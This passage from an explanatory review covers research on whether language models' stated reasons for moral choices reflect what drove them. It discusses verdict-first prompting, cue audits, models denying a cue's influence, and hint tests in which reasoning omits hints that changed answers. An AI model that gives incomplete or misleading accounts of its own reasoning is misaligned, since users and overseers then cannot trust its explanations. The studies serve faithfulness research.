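Order may not be the only cause of the shift. When a prompt asked for a decision and then a "Scratchpad", most models wrote the scratchpad first anyway, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the verdict-first prompt. The two prompts therefore differ in wording as well as order. Running the reasons-first prompt with the new name would separate the two effects. The judge model may also contribute, because the researchers checked its labels only on reasons written before a verdict. If it finds consequentialist grounds too often in reasons written afterward, part of the shift is coding error.

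Models that decided before giving reasons gave more consequentialist ones, even though they saved the larger group less often and so had fewer chances to cite the number of lives. Different verdicts therefore don't easily explain the shift. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models decided from associations learned in training and then constructed a justification. The results fit this explanation but don't test it.

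*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) makes a related comparison of five frontier models with thinking switched on and off. It draws on full reasoning text from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 but only summaries from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the verdicts are easier to compare than the reasons.

### Why correlation isn't enough

Samway and colleagues also checked whether models that often give a certain reason tend to save the larger group. The correlations were generally much stronger when models gave their reasons before the verdict. The researchers accept that this can't establish causality, but think it suggests that reasoning given before the verdict is more faithful than explanations given afterwards.

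A model that rationalized every choice could produce the same correlation. Suppose it picks the larger group by default and then writes that more lives should be saved. Its stated reasons would match its choices perfectly without ever influencing them. The correlations also compare averages between models, so they can't show whether a reason and a choice went together in any single answer.

Another possible explanation for the weaker correlations in the verdict-first condition is that deciding without reasoning makes models more prone to habits such as picking option A, whoever is in it. A model with that habit would save the larger group only about half the time. Its choices would be noisier and so correlate less with any grounds, including those that had some influence.

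### Pushing a choice in both directions

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* tests experimentally how cues influence a model's choices. In its main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save. Each group has one to ten members, and the groups differ in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The model answers without a cue, with a cue that favours one group, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other.

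The researchers used seven kinds of cue. In one, the user writes "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups, and in another, the user thinks they heard somewhere that people prefer to save that group. Others cite a survey, appeal to the user's happiness or give three earlier examples in which the favoured group was saved despite being smaller. The researchers tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning. They repeated the experiment on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems.

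| | Who to save | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by a cue (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average drift when the question was repeated without a cue | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Share of significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The cues clearly influenced the models' choices. Models that looked neutral could also be much easier to push in one direction than the other. Without reasoning, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast showed no gender preference. Giving it a man's role did not change this, but when given a woman's role, it saved the women 99 per cent of the time.

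Reasoning also changed the verdicts. Models picked the larger group in 97 per cent of cases with reasoning and 82 per cent without, in line with the older models in MoralLens. Cues still influenced the models when they reasoned. When models chose whom to save, reasoning reduced the average effect of social pressure by 65 per cent but more than tripled the average effect of the three examples.

The researchers also tried cues with no bearing on the choice, such as a survey showing that one group listens to more jazz. For most of the models they tested this way, relevant cues had over twice the effect of irrelevant ones. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, on which the jazz survey had a larger average effect than the survey about whom to save. Some meaningless details also had effects. After a false sum, GPT-5.2 with reasoning favoured poor people about 11 per cent less and chose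 the larger group more often. A coder who read only its reasons would have no cause to suspect that the sum had affected its choices.

### What a model says about its own influences

In a follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their choice and whether it had worked. They looked at conditions in which a cue had significantly moved choices in the wrong direction. In 78 per cent of these trials, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. GPT-5.2 accounted for 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. In the 100 from DeepSeek, the model admitted an effect 92 per cent of the time.

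The 78 per cent isn't a rate of false denials, because the researchers measured the shift over a whole condition, whereas each denial concerns one choice, which might have been the same without the cue. For example, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 58 per cent of trials without a cue and in 74 per cent when the user preferred the old. The cue may have changed only 16 choices in 100, in which case the model could truthfully have denied its influence in the other 84.

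In one published example, GPT-5.2 received a hint that people prefer to save the elderly but chose the other group. It wrote that the hint "didn't affect my choice" because its option saved three people rather than two. This denial is probably true, since without a hint GPT-5.2 picked the larger group over 95 per cent of the time when choosing between age groups.

On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported being influenced by the cue in 79 per cent of trials from conditions where the cue worked as intended, but in only 25 per cent of trials from conditions where it backfired. The model may simply infer influence from whether its choice matches the cue. If so, its self-report adds little to what an outside observer could work out.

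### "Mentioned and acted on"

The study also uses a judge model to code the reasoning for 17 grounds, such as saving more lives or equal moral worth. The judge model labels each ground as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on.

A coder can't tell from text alone whether a model acted on a ground. The instructions therefore count a ground as "acted on" if the model claims to base its decision on it, even if the decision contradicts it. "Mentioned but not acted on" covers grounds that the model dismisses, leaves unresolved or raises without clear commitment. These definitions are workable, but "claimed as a reason" would be a better name than "acted on", because coders record only what the model claims.

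In some traces, the stated reason contradicts the model's choice. The researchers examined cases without a cue in which a model saved the smaller of two groups that differed by at least two people. In 11.4 per cent of these traces, the main stated reason was saving more lives. Of these 38 traces, 36 came from DeepSeek V3.2, which seems to have mixed up the two options.

Comparing the reasons with the verdict can expose a contradiction like this, but a consistent answer may still omit what influenced it. When models wrote that they would follow a cue, its effect was comparatively large, and when they rejected it, the median effect was zero. Yet some cues that a trace never mentioned had strong effects. (Each of these comparisons rests on about eight answers per condition, so chance probably accounts for some of them.)

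The same limit applies to coding the harm in A3 as "relied on". The code means that Answer A presents the loss as its reason for telling her. Only an experiment such as removing the mortgage can show whether the advice depends on that loss.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Most evidence on unfaithful reasoning comes from factual questions. In a typical test, the researcher adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor favours it. *CRoS* (2026) counts only questions that the model first answered correctly and then, after the hint, changed to the suggested wrong answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

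Young traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing features in prompts changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did so 39 per cent of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in under 2 per cent of cases.

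In early 2026, Young tested 12 models with openly released weights on 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates were lower when the hint was an authority's opinion (53.9 per cent) or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier (35.5 per cent). These social hints most resemble what a user might include in a request for moral advice.

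A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of thinking traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same kind of search, warns that keywords can miss paraphrases in either text. Its list also includes common words such as "pattern" and "source", which could easily appear by chance in a long trace, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, coders who see only final answers probably miss many of these acknowledgements.

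The scores also depend heavily on the coder. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automated coders to the same 10,276 answers that had followed a hint. A keyword search counted 74.4 per cent as faithful. Adding a panel of three judge models raised this to 82.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave 69.7 per cent.

The coders disagreed most when the hint was an authority's opinion. The panel method judged 97.3 per cent of these traces faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged 53.9 per cent faithful. Cohen's kappa was only 0.06, partly because the panel method hardly ever used the "unfaithful" label, but the two coders still disagreed on 885 of 2,034 traces. In all but two of these cases, the panel method accepted the trace and Claude rejected it. Young attributes this to different standards, because the panel method looked for any mention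 of the hint and Claude looked for signs that the answer depended on it. "The professor suggests B, but let me check" would meet only the panel method's standard. The choice of coder also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

The hint test doesn't transfer directly to moral dilemmas. It needs a question with a correct answer, so that a switch to the wrong one can be attributed to the hint. The sister's case has no agreed answer, so a researcher would have to compare how often the advice changes with and without the hint, and couldn't be sure which individual answers the hint had changed.

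### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly classes such incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, the test classed at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. The models had therefore sometimes used the reasoning even though it didn't mention the hint.

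They also found that more attempts made a mention more likely. If a model follows the hint in $n$ sampled answers and mentions it in $c$ of them, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers mentions it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With a professor's hint and 16 attempts, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

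The increase supports their view less than it seems to. If 13 of 128 answers mention the hint, the formula gives about an 84 per cent chance that at least one of 16 answers will mention it, but a user who reads one answer will see a mention only about one time in ten. The higher figure shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but it doesn't show that a typical explanation is adequate.

Their causal analysis is more persuasive. Part of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In the sister example, the brother's tone might similarly lead the model to focus on the possible loss, and this might lead it to advise telling her. A3 would then be a real cause of the verdict, but Answer A would still omit why the model focused on the loss so much.

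### Reasons that users can contest

Some researchers study stated reasons without claiming that those reasons caused the verdict. Machidon and colleagues call them "expressed moral grounds", reasons that people can inspect, contest and compare with their own. They compare people's grounds with models' grounds, and say explicitly that they don't treat the comparison as evidence of what caused the models' outputs.

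There is a good case for this approach, because the brother reads the reasons in Answer A and may act on them, even though he never sees the process that produced them. He can check whether his sister is about to sign, or object that his promise was more serious than the model assumed. If he reads Answer B, he can reject the idea that family comes first. He might also repeat the argument to his sister, and its effect on her won't depend on how the model arrived at it. A model that gives the same kind of reason to many users could influence how they think about promises, even if that reason never influences its own verdicts.

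*MOREBENCH* defends the study of thinking traces differently. It argues that traces can contain useful information when a task needs working memory, and that moral reasoning is arguably such a task because a model has to identify and weigh several considerations. This is plausible for long, complicated cases, but less convincing for a short question that a model could answer without writing anything first.

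Stated reasons can still mislead people who assume they show how the model decided. The high-stage justifications that Kasat and colleagues found alongside lower-stage choices may be an example. A brother who sees the model carefully weigh the promise and the loss may conclude that an impartial adviser agrees with him. If the model was only following his tone, its agreement gives him no independent support, however good the argument is. He could check by asking again in a new conversation and sounding as though he would rather keep quiet.
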